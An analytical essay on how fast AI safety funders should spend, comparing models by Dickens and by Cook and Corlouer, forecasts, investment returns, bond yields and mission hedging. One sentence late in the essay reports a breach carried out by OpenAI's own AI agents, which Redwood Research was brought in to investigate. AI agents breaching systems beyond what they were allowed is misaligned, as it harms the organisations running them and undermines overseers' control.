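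The same method now gives a much wider range. With a Metaculus median of November 2030, the yearly probability of AGI is about 16%, more than five times Dickens's upper figure. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, so counting only extinction gives a yearly probability of about 0.16%. The hundredfold difference between these figures comes entirely from the assumed chance that AGI would make money useless.

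Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that it often would not. Forecasters expect that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by about 7% a year and 6.5% of people will be living in extreme poverty. Only 35 people had answered each of these questions, and even if money can still help the poor after AGI, it may no longer be able to make AI safer. Even so, a funder that adds all of h to δ assumes the worst case for saved money.

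The simplest correction is to multiply h by the chance that arrival makes money useless before adding it. If that chance is 50%, the funder adds 4.95% instead of 9.9%, and the best rate when η is 1 falls from 10.4% to about 5.5%. But this assumes the danger keeps returning at the same strength. If transformative AI arrives only once, and money that survives the arrival is safe from then on, the best rate is far lower.

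Because the investment return drops out when η is 1, the funder should give each year a share in proportion to the chance that money will still be useful then, discounted at rate δ. The first year's share is therefore one divided by the expected number of useful years, with later years counting for less. With a seven-year median, the expected number is 1/0.104, or about 9.6 years, if arrival always makes money useless, and 1/0.005, or 200 years, if it never does. A 10% chance that money stays useful after arrival raises the average to about 29 years, which cuts the best spending rate from 10.4% to 3.5%.

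| Chance that money stays as useful after arrival | Best rate, δ = 0.5% | Best rate, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The effect is so strong when δ is 0.5% because the fund could then do good for centuries after AI arrives. When δ is 2%, the rate that Cook and Corlouer used for other risks, a small chance that money stays useful matters less. MacAskill's suggestion that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029 is about 1.6% a year. That is lower than any rate in the table of forecasts, so if money became useless when AI arrived, even the expert panel's long timelines would not justify spending so slowly with an η of 1 or 2. A good chance that money stays useful could justify it even with a seven-year median.

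### Hazards that rise and fall

The chance of AI arriving probably varies from year to year. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post about transformative AI, converted two timelines with medians of 2040 and 2059 into fixed yearly probabilities of 3.8% and 1.9%, but criticised this method. It argued that arrival is more likely in the years just before the median than in the next few years, and that some probability should also fall after the median. It proposed tracking the chance, for each year, that no major change has happened yet.

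The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel follow this pattern. Its experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100. After adjusting for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by then, the hazard is about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% from 2039 to 2050, 2.7% from 2050 to 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century.

With shorter timelines, the hazard can start high and fall quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI able to replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. These figures imply a hazard of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the next five years. His own model had given nearly 90% by 2035, which he thought was too confident.

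A hazard also falls over time when a funder is unsure which forecasters to trust. Suppose it gives equal weight to the Metaculus hazard of 18% and the expert panel's 2.9%, which average about 10.5%. If ten years pass without transformative AI, the funder should be about 80% confident in the slower forecast, and its hazard will have dropped to 5.6%. The chance that the slower forecast is right lowers the best spending rate even today. When η is 1 and arrival makes money useless, that rate is 5.7%, about half of what the formula gives for a constant hazard of 10.5%.

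A funder in this position should spend quickly at first and slow down if AI arrives late. In the toy model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the optimal spending rate for a median timeline of one decade is 5% a year for ten years, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't appeared.

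## Models that compute a full spending schedule

When the hazard rises and falls, the best spending rate changes too, so a funder needs a schedule that sets an amount for each year until transformative AI arrives. Three models compute such schedules for AI safety money. For a median arrival date seven to ten years away, the spending rates in the first years are about 5%, about 20%, and 25% to 35% a year. Most of the gap between 5% and the higher rates comes from one assumption about what leftover money is worth once AI has arrived.

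### A model that values leftover money

Dickens wrote *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* in 2021 to test the intuition that funders should spend faster if AGI is close. The intuition could be wrong because people reason badly about compound growth. Dickens had already spent about 200 hours on models in which extinction risk recurs every year, but couldn't solve them. The 2021 model is simpler because the risk occurs only once.

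In the model, all AI safety donors act as one funder with a fixed sum. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly, and otherwise everyone dies. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough, so Dickens gives both a log-normal distribution. If the median wait for AGI is 30 years, this distribution makes a wait of more than 60 years as likely as one of less than 15. It also has a long tail, so a wait of 300 years is still plausible.

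The funder picks the schedule that makes the following product, added up over two centuries, as large as possible:

chance that AGI arrives in a given decade × chance that the research done so far is enough × logarithm of the money left

With a median date for AGI of 2050, which Dickens took from a review of expert surveys, the funder spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Within a few decades of the median, it spends about 30% of its money per decade, or 3% a year, and it slows down if 2050 passes without AGI. With a median 100 years away, it spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even with a median only ten years away, spending peaks at 5% a year.

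The rates stay this low because every dollar spent on research reduces the reward for surviving. Suppose the funder has $1 billion and a 50% chance of survival, and can spend half the money on research just before AGI arrives. If money is measured in millions of dollars, spending half lowers the logarithm of the funder's money from 6.9 to 6.2, so the research is worth buying only if it raises the chance of survival above 55.6%. A funder that cared only about survival would buy it for any increase. The threshold also depends on the unit, which has no economic meaning but helps determine how bad extinction is compared with having less money. If money is measured in single dollars, the logarithm falls from 20.7 to 20.0, and any chance above 51.7% is enough.

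William Kiely, a commenter, objected to giving leftover money any weight. Kiely argued that if a friendly AGI can deal with all later extinction risks, the future is astronomically valuable and the funder's remaining capital hardly changes that value, so the funder should simply maximise the chance of friendly AGI. Dickens replied that an earlier draft did exactly that. The funder spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions it spent all its remaining money at once, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before. Dickens changed the model because a funder that can buy nothing except safety research will obviously buy a lot of it. A finding that short timelines call for faster spending is stronger if it holds when money has other uses.

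Kiely's version seems the better guide for money already set aside for AI safety. In the 2021 model, the funder can buy only safety research before AGI but can spend on anything afterwards, which Kiely called a weird constraint. Kiely suggested dividing the money between AI safety and other causes, each with its own spending schedule. The 3% and 5% rates are therefore best read as low estimates that apply to a donor who cares about many causes and expects money to stay useful after AGI. Both versions also assume that any amount of money can be turned into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

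### A model of research and influence

Cook and Corlouer adopted the objective that Kiely preferred. The funder in their model maximises the chance that AGI goes well and places no value on leftover money. It can buy research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. It can also buy influence over how others develop AGI, through personal connections or policy.

Three quantities change from year to year. With the best guesses for the main inputs filled in, and spending in millions of dollars, the equations are:

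change in money = r × money − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × c − 0.25 × influence

The exponents on spending determine how quickly returns diminish, and correspond to an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. Doubling a year's spending produces 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI technology changes. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies where a funder has contacts may fall behind others. Having some influence makes it cheaper to gain more.

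The factor c stands for competition. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much, as companies, governments and others tried to steer the same developers.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness, which the model writes as S. Each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is:

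Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This S-shaped curve is nearly flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle, and flat again near certain success. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets the steepness. The funder maximises the integral over all future dates of Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt), where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and δ covers risks other than AGI.

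Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% a year forever.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
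|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 10% | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 4% | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

Two of the hard cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for them in different passages. Overall, the best spending rates are between about 5% and 35% a year, compared with the 1% to 3% they thought funders were spending.

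These rates use up the fund more slowly than they appear to. Cook and Corlouer assumed that AI safety money was growing by 20% a year in 2022, mostly because new donors had been arriving, and that growth would fall towards 8.5% over about ten years. A funder that spent 18% in the first year would therefore have ended the year with slightly more than it started with.

A harder problem calls for faster spending when the median timeline is 2030, but slower spending when it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the hard case, the funder needs about 64 more units of preparedness to reach an even chance of success, compared with 22 in the medium case and 5 in the easy one. If it has decades, it can save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving gains it little if it has only eight years.

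### What moves the answer

The size of the budget matters for the same reason. Cook and Corlouer's standard budget is $4 billion, which gives a discounted chance of success of 0.32. With ten times as much, the funder can aim for the steep part of the curve immediately and spends at a much higher rate, and the discounted chance of success is 0.67. With a tenth as much, the funder saves first, and the discounted chance is 0.09.

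If the funder's money grows more slowly, the best spending rate falls, though it remains above what funders were actually spending. In the previous section's simple formula, slower growth instead raises the best rate whenever η is below 1. The results differ probably because slower growth acts here like a smaller budget, which the S-shaped curve makes a reason to save, and the simple formula has no such curve. Steeper diminishing returns also lower the best rate, while a higher discount rate raises it.

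The schedule also depends on how well research and influence can replace each other. If neither can replace the other, the funder has to spend quickly to gain influence, because it starts with much more research than influence. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper.

The figures in the table assume that AGI arrives without a usable warning. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can still spend some of its remaining money. Spending 10% of that money over six months raised the value of the best plan by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. They expected research money to do little during the warning, since perhaps only a few people inside the leading company would have the access they needed. Doubling research spending in that period added less than 4%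 to the research produced. To their surprise, the prospect of a warning also raised the best spending rate beforehand.

Trammell found a flaw in this part of the model. The unit of money affects whether a grant does more before the warning or after it. When $100 million is entered as 100, the research term is 4.0 before the warning and 1.3 after it. When it is entered as 0.1 billion, the term is 0.5 before and 0.9 after. Cook replied that the main results leave out spending after a warning and that counting in millions avoids the reversal, but later acknowledged not having computed corrected results. The 36% and 56% gains are therefore unreliable. Cook also accepted that the main spending rates are probably too high if many good grants become available after a warning.

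### When to save for a late arrival

A funder that expects AGI soon might still save money in case it comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the best plan. In their example, the median date is 2030, but the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 is 0.1%. At that point, one more unit of preparedness adds 0.01 percentage points. Near the middle of the same curve, one more unit adds 2.5 points, but the middle is 69 units away. If the funder can't reach the middle by 2030 but could within a few decades, almost all the good it can do is in futures where AGI comes late.

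The example also depends on a low discount rate, which Cook and Corlouer set at 0.5%, and on influence either staying affordable or not mattering much. Otherwise the funder loses more by waiting than its investments earn. If no amount of spending this century could reach the steep part of the curve, the funder should spend at a steadier rate.

Spending fast can also make sense when AGI is probably decades away. Suppose the median AGI forecast is 2050, but success depends heavily on influence, and influence either fades quickly or is about to become expensive. The funder should then spend fast now because the opportunity to buy influence will not last. Cook and Corlouer thought this case deserved more study for the same reason.

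They said the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it credits the funder with all research, including research other people pay for. If universities, companies and governments do most of the research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also gives the funder no way to delay AGI, for example by supporting laws that slow its development. It has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more".

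Cook later reran the model, drawing nearly all of these inputs at random from ranges, to find a spending rule that works reasonably well across many possible worlds. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The run used few samples and allowed spending after a warning, which probably lowered the result. Even so, a funder that is unsure about everything in the model has little reason to adopt the 25% to 35% rates, which come from runs with a 2030 median.

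Cook and Corlouer's second model separates building capacity from using it. Capacity includes skills, people and trust, which can grow or be used up on direct work whose benefits fade within a few years. In the model, a funder whose median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050 should use at most about 3% of its capacity a year in the near term. If the median is 2030, it should use 5% to 10%. So a funder could spend money quickly, for example on training people, while those people save their greatest effort for when AGI is closer.

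### How much a better schedule is worth

The gains in the table are relative, so if a poor schedule gives a 20% chance of success, one that does 15% better gives a 23% chance. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule generally does 5% to 15% better than spending exactly what the fund earns.

Relying on a badly wrong timeline does more harm than that. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a timeline with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus timeline at the time, which had a median of 2039. A funder nearly certain of the wrong timeline could raise its expected success by about 20% to 40% if it switched to the right one and changed its schedule to match. But a funder whose confidence in the shorter timeline rose from 40% to 60% gained almost nothing by changing its schedule. This suggests that funders need not revise their budgets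 each time a forecast shifts by a few months.

Timing gains are similar in size for a donor with no special concern about AI. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* (Irlam 2017) models a 25-year-old with $200,000 to give over a lifetime, with investment returns that vary at random. It finds the best gift for each age and level of wealth by working backwards from the last possible year, when the donor gives everything away. The best schedule did 29% more good than giving a nearly constant amount when the discount rate was 3%, which favours giving late, and 19% more when it was 10%, which favours giving early.

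Choosing better investments did at least as much. Irlam found that investing in shares of small, cheaply priced companies did 29% to 101% more good than investing in a standard mix of shares and bonds. This result depends on the assumption that those shares would return an average of 6.5% a year, against 2.9% for the mix.

Irlam also described how the best time to give could depend on a cause's stage of development, using AI risk as the example. Money achieves little if it is given very early, when nobody knows what to do, or very late, when the problem has grown too big. In between, a donor whose money is invested should wait until the value of a gift starts falling by more each year than the investments earn.

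### Equal gifts until an unknown date

Dickens returned to the problem in May 2026 with a much simpler rule, which is to give the same amount every year until the singularity. Early gifts can have compounding effects, while late gifts benefit from better information, and Dickens did not know which matters more. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how many years to divide the money by.

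Dickens proposes dividing the fund according to the probability of each possible date of the singularity. Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Half the fund follows the five-year plan, which gives away 20% of that half each year, and the other half follows the ten-year plan, which gives away 10%. Together they give 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and, if the singularity has not come by then, 5% in each of the next five.

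A funder that maximises expected log value (η = 1) would choose slightly different amounts. Each year it would give in proportion to the chance that the singularity hasn't happened yet. That chance is 1 for each of the first five years and 0.5 for each of the next five, which adds up to 7.5. The funder would therefore give 1/7.5 of the fund, or 13.3%, in each of the first five years and half as much in each of the next five.

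| Rule | Each of years 1–5 | Each of years 6–10 | Unspent if AI arrives after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's average of equal gifts | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Highest expected log value | 13.3% | 6.7% | 33.3% |

All the figures are shares of the original fund and assume no investment return. The choice between the two rules matters little here. For a funder with logarithmic value, following Dickens's rule is as bad as losing about 1.7% of the fund.

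The rules can differ much more when the possible dates are further apart. If T is the number of years until the singularity, Dickens's first gift is the average of 1/T, while the log-value funder's first gift is 1 divided by the average of T. The two are equal when the date is certain. Under uncertainty, very short possible waits raise the average of 1/T, and very long ones raise the average of T, which lowers the log-value funder's first gift.

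Under Dickens's rule, a funder whose median AI timeline is seven years gives about 20% of the fund in the first year. A donor who knew the date was exactly seven years away would give 14%, so uncertainty raises first-year spending. Dickens got roughly this result with both a log-normal timeline and a Pareto timeline, which has a longer tail and rules out arrival in the first three years. A log-normal timeline that produces a first gift of 20% has an average wait of about 9.8 years, so the log-value funder would give only about 10% in the first year.

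Experts' timelines differ enough for this to matter. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a January 2025 prediction that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. It contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A donor starting in 2027 who split the odds evenly between arrival at the end of 2027 and at the end of 2045 would give away 53% of the fund in the first year under Dickens's rule and 10% under the log-value rule.

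Dickens's weakest assumption is that averaging the plans is the right way to handle uncertainty. The rule doesn't maximise any stated measure of value, and Dickens lists an explicit model of the choice between early and late gifts as a possible extension. The rule also leaves out investment returns. Dickens expects returns of about 5% a year after inflation, which would change the result little, though one commenter expects far more from AI investments. Dickens advises recalculating before every gift, since each year without a singularity changes the timeline.

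### Why the answers differ, and which inputs are out of date

| Model | Median arrival | Early spending per year | Growth of unspent money | Value of money after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 10 years away | 5% | Market return | Logarithm of what is left |
| Cook and Corlouer, 2022 | 8 years away | 25–35% | 20%, falling to 8.5% | None |
| Dickens, 2026 | 7 years away | About 20% of the original fund | None | None |

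In Dickens's discarded 2021 draft, the funder spent far more each decade than it did after Dickens gave leftover money a value, which shows how much the last column matters. The gap between Cook and Corlouer's rates and Dickens's 2026 rule has more to do with how fast the funder's money grows. A funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend 25% a year and its fund will shrink only slowly, while every gift shrinks the fund of one that earns nothing.

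Several inputs from 2021 and 2022 are out of date, most of all the arrival dates. Cook and Corlouer cited a Metaculus median of 2040, with a middle range from 2030 to 2072. The median is now November 2030, about four years away, which is closer than any date they tried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advised them on the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In all three models, a closer date generally means faster spending.

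The 2050 median in Dickens's 2021 model still matches the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. But 2050 is now 24 years away instead of 29, so even a funder that trusts those experts should spend somewhat faster than it would have in 2021.

The budget has both fallen and risen since the essay was published. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted across all causes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within three weeks of publication. At the 15% share they assumed for AI risk, the remainder gives a budget of about $2.3 billion instead of $4 billion, which would have lowered the best spending rate. The same share of the $370 billion that Ransohoff attributed to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors would be about $55 billion, nearly fourteen times the original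 budget, and would raise the rate sharply. But those donors have not promised that share to AI safety, and they may not be able to sell their holdings soon.

The assumed growth of 20% a year also came from a period when the total included Bankman-Fried's fortune. The best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's model is lower if AI safety money now grows more slowly than that, and higher if gains in AI shares make it grow faster.

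By their estimates, about 37% of the influence funders had in 2022 would remain four years later if nobody had added to it. If success depends on influence, the need to rebuild it is a reason to spend now. But competition to shape AI development has probably also become much stronger since 2022. If influence is already expensive, funders gain less by rushing to buy it before the price rises further.

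Of the model's inputs, the value of money during a warning could lower the best spending rate the most. Cook and Corlouer assumed that research money would achieve very little in the last months before AGI, because so few people could use it. They noted that a user who expects powerful AI tools to be available then should enter much higher returns. If a funder could hire AI systems to do safety research in those months, saved money would be worth more and the best spending rate beforehand would probably be lower, even with a median AGI date only four years away.

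## Expected returns on AI investments and their effect on spending

Most of the calculations so far assume that a funder's money earns 5% a year after inflation. Many AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies and hope to earn several times that. Whether these higher expected returns are a reason to keep the shares and give later depends on η, which sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar of grants falls.

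### What a 30% return does to the spending rate

The funder in the earlier example has a median date for transformative AI seven years away (h = 9.9%, δ = 0.5%) and expects money to become useless when AI arrives. The formula (rη − r + δ + h)/η gives this funder these spending rates at two levels of investment return.

| η | Best rate if r = 5% | Best rate if r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7% | 20.2% |
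| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | −9.2% (impossible) |

With an η of 2, the funder should spend more than twice as fast when its shares earn more. With an η of 1, the return again makes no difference. With an η of 0.7, the value Cook and Corlouer used for research, the spending rate falls to 2%. With an η of 0.5, the funder should postpone its grants forever, because each year of delay makes the whole plan about 5% better, even allowing for the chance that AI arrives in the meantime.

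A high return favors saving because each saved dollar grows, but it also favors spending now because the funder will be richer later and each extra dollar will do less good. At a continuously compounded 30%, money grows about eightfold in seven years. If the funder's yearly budget also grows eightfold, it will fund work it would turn down today. With an η of 2, each of the eight dollars does about 1/67 as much good as a dollar spent now, so together they do about an eighth as much. With an η of 0.5, each does about a third as much, so together they do nearly three times as much. Even after halving that for the chance that AI comes first, waiting does more good than spending now.

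The table treats the 30% return as certain, but returns on shares are uncertain. If returns vary from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the funder should replace r with r − ησ²/2. For example, if its shares earn 30% on average with a σ of 40%, a funder with an η of 2 should plan as if it earned a guaranteed 14%. This lowers its best spending rate from 20% to about 12%.

This correction comes from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. Merton also found that an investor's discount rate affects how fast they should spend but not what they should hold. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* (Dickens, 2022) applied this result to donors and concluded that patient ones should invest much like everyone else. By the same reasoning, short AI timelines are a reason to spend faster but not, on their own, a reason to buy AI shares. The result no longer holds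 if the shares do well specifically when AI arrives early.

### Whether AI shares will earn that much

In the comments on the equal-gifts rule, OscarD told Dickens that it was reasonable to expect returns of 50% to 100% a year from investments chosen on the view that AI will transform the economy. OscarD based this partly on the record of two hedge funds that invest this way, which are hard to get into without being very wealthy, and partly on a rough calculation. If AI, robotics, chips and their supply chains make up about 3% of the world's capital today and become the vast majority of it after an intelligence explosion, their owners would gain about thirtyfold over a decade or so. MacAskill's case for saving relies on a similar forecast of 10-fold to 100-fold returns.

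A thirtyfold gain over ten years is about 40% a year, which is already below OscarD's range, and it depends on an intelligence explosion happening. With a 20% chance of one within the decade and no gain otherwise, the expected multiple is 6.8, or about 21% a year. An industry's share of the world's capital can also grow without enriching its early owners to the same degree, because new investors keep adding money. Anthropic, for example, raised more than $80 billion in its November share offering, according to a New York Times article reposted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. But total capital would probably grow quickly during an intelligence explosion, which would push the multiple back up.

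Dickens objected to the method, arguing that a donor who extrapolates from history should use the long-run market return of about 5%. A donor who has a reason to expect more should explain why share prices don't already reflect it, since other investors can also see that AI funds have done well. Dickens added that shares which do unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to fall back to average.

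The point about reversals is weaker, since Dickens's own 2022 essay describes the tendency as slight. The point about prices is harder to answer. OscarD accepted that a believer in efficient markets might call the forecast "lunacy", and Dickens accepted that AI shares may be a good investment. They are volatile, however. Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that chip makers' shares had dropped more than 20% by late August 2026.

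### Interest rates as evidence about AI timelines

If share prices already allow for fast AI progress, a donor can't expect to beat the market by betting on it. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used long-term real interest rates, the interest that lenders earn above inflation, to infer what investors believed about AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and may want to borrow against their future wealth. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save either. In both cases, lenders would demand more interest. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

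If markets are right, h is low and a donor can spend slowly. If markets are wrong, h may be high, but a donor who recognizes the error might also earn unusually high returns.

They chose interest rates over share prices because AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

In theory, investors who saw a 9.9% annual hazard of their savings becoming useless would want roughly 9.9 percentage points of extra interest. In August 2026, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was only about 3% (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Even if AI accounted for all of that yield, the implied hazard would be 3% a year and the median arrival date 23 years away, close to the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Ordinary growth and impatience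 must explain part of the yield, so the theory implies that investors expect AI even later.

Real yields have nonetheless moved in the predicted direction. The 3% was close to an 18-year high, and Phillips (2026) reported in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* that the five-year real yield rose another 0.66 percentage points in one month that autumn. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank told Yasmin that the bond market might be anticipating a productivity boom from AI. But Robertson's sources also pointed to government deficits, expected rate rises and heavy borrowing by the big technology companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice the total for all of 2025. Yields were also around this level in 2008, when hardly any investors were thinking about transformative AI.

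A more direct test gave the opposite result. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI. Taken at face value, these results suggest that investors responded to news of AI progress by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction.

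Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For example, AI might shift wealth towards shareholders and worsen the prospects of the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. The pattern may also depend on who can use the model. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

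In an economic model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets climbs from 6% to more than 20% a year. The simple theory could therefore be far off. In such a world, low interest rates would be compatible with both short timelines and very high returns on shares, though much of that return would be compensation for risk.

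Another objection is that investors have no way to profit from correcting interest rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis) argues that a bet on short timelines ties up money until the investor is either dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. An investor who expects AI soon will instead spend more, and no individual can spend enough to move the market. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the 2023 argument, commented that nobody pays analysts to work out whether clients should stop saving because the world may end.

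These objections are good reasons not to infer a low hazard from bond yields, but they don't help OscarD much. The same reader thought traders do have an incentive to correct the prices of shares relative to one another, because a trader who spots an underpriced company can get rich within a few years and enjoy the money. That supports Dickens's view that investors have already priced in the obvious case for AI shares.

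### Holding assets that pay when money matters most

A donor can have a reason to buy AI shares without expecting them to beat the market. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for the idea that donors should prefer investments that leave them with more money in the futures where money does more good. People call this mission hedging when those are the futures where the problem gets worse.

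Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. A dollar spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one unit if it is slow. A donor has $100 million and can buy either an ordinary share fund or AI shares, both with the same expected return.

| Investment | Value if AI is fast | Value if AI is slow | Expected good, in millions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share fund | $150 million | $150 million | 300 |
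| AI shares | $250 million | $50 million | 400 |

If a given sum does three units of good when AI is fast and one when it is slow, AI shares do a third more good than the ordinary fund, although they earn no more on average. If money instead does three units of good when AI is slow, perhaps because there is more time to use it, and one when AI is fast, AI shares do a third less good than the ordinary fund.

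The example assumes that every dollar in a given future is equally valuable. A donor whose spending has diminishing returns would hold a mix of AI stocks and other assets. If value grows with the logarithm of money, then with the original numbers the best share of AI stocks is 75%, which leaves the donor three times as rich in the fast future as in the slow one.

According to *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, the economist Roth Tran proved in 2019 that donors should generally invest more in companies they consider harmful than they would for profit alone, as long as their grants do more good when the harm gets worse. The proof does not determine how much more. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress* applied this strategy, called mission hedging, to AI under a range of assumptions. It found that using the next dollar to hedge was usually worse than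 putting it into a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

AI shares may also be the wrong hedge. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question to the effective altruism (EA) community, suggests that AI shares would probably crash when AGI is going badly, which is when donations are needed most. The post acknowledges the counterargument that AI shares are more likely to fall because AI has disappointed investors, but argues that the technical evidence makes disappointment unlikely. However, if AI companies prosper for several years before the danger peaks, donors can sell their shares in time.

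Buying AI shares might also speed up AI development. Money paid in a share offering goes straight to the company. Buying from another investor doesn't, but enough buying raises the share price and makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. A small donor's purchases of shares in a trillion-dollar company have hardly any effect, but an early investment can have a large one. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first backers, says in the article Jacobine reposted that he and Cari Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should now slow down.

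Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. A funder with $1 billion in AI companies loses $300 million if it helps pass a law that cuts the value of its shares by 30%. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but the nonprofit will still have less to give away if Anthropic's shares fall.

### When safety budgets depend on AI companies

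The 75% in the example is the best share for all the money in the field, not for each donor. Suppose other donors have $900 million, all in AI shares, and a new donor arrives with $100 million. The field would be best off with $750 million of its $1 billion in AI shares. It already has more than that, so the new donor should buy none. *When to diversify* likewise notes that mission correlation can be a reason either to concentrate investments or to spread them out.

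AI safety is probably closer to the overinvested case. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". One example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving that OpenAI brought in to help investigate a breach by OpenAI's own AI agents. The new donors can't diversify quickly, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reports. An 80% fall in the share price before then would shrink the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion at the offering price to about $22 billion.

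About five people with relevant knowledge commented on Chen's October 2026 questions, including the one about an 80% crash within two years. One of them gave an answer to that question that was not a careful forecast: the chance was "not that low", the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, and a human guess would have been higher if anything. Chen also suspected that established funders such as Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI.

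For a funder that holds only AI shares, a 10% chance of losing 80% of the fund means an expected loss of 8%. With logarithmic value, however, the risk is as bad as losing 15% for certain, and with an η of 2 it is as bad as losing 29%, because the remaining fifth of the money would have to cover the most important grants.

Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might be fine, since funding would do much less good after one. A crash would probably mean that AI was improving more slowly than investors had hoped, so the danger would be further off. If money did half as much good after a crash, the logarithmic funder's loss would be equivalent to about 8% instead of 15%.

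The reply doesn't account for how much poorer the rest of the field would be after a crash. Suppose AI safety donors have $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI shares. An 80% crash in those shares leaves them with $3.6 billion. If the value of spending is logarithmic, an extra dollar then does about 2.8 times as much good as before, other things being equal. A dollar kept out of AI shares would therefore be more useful after the crash unless the slower pace of AI cut the value of safety work by about 64% or more.

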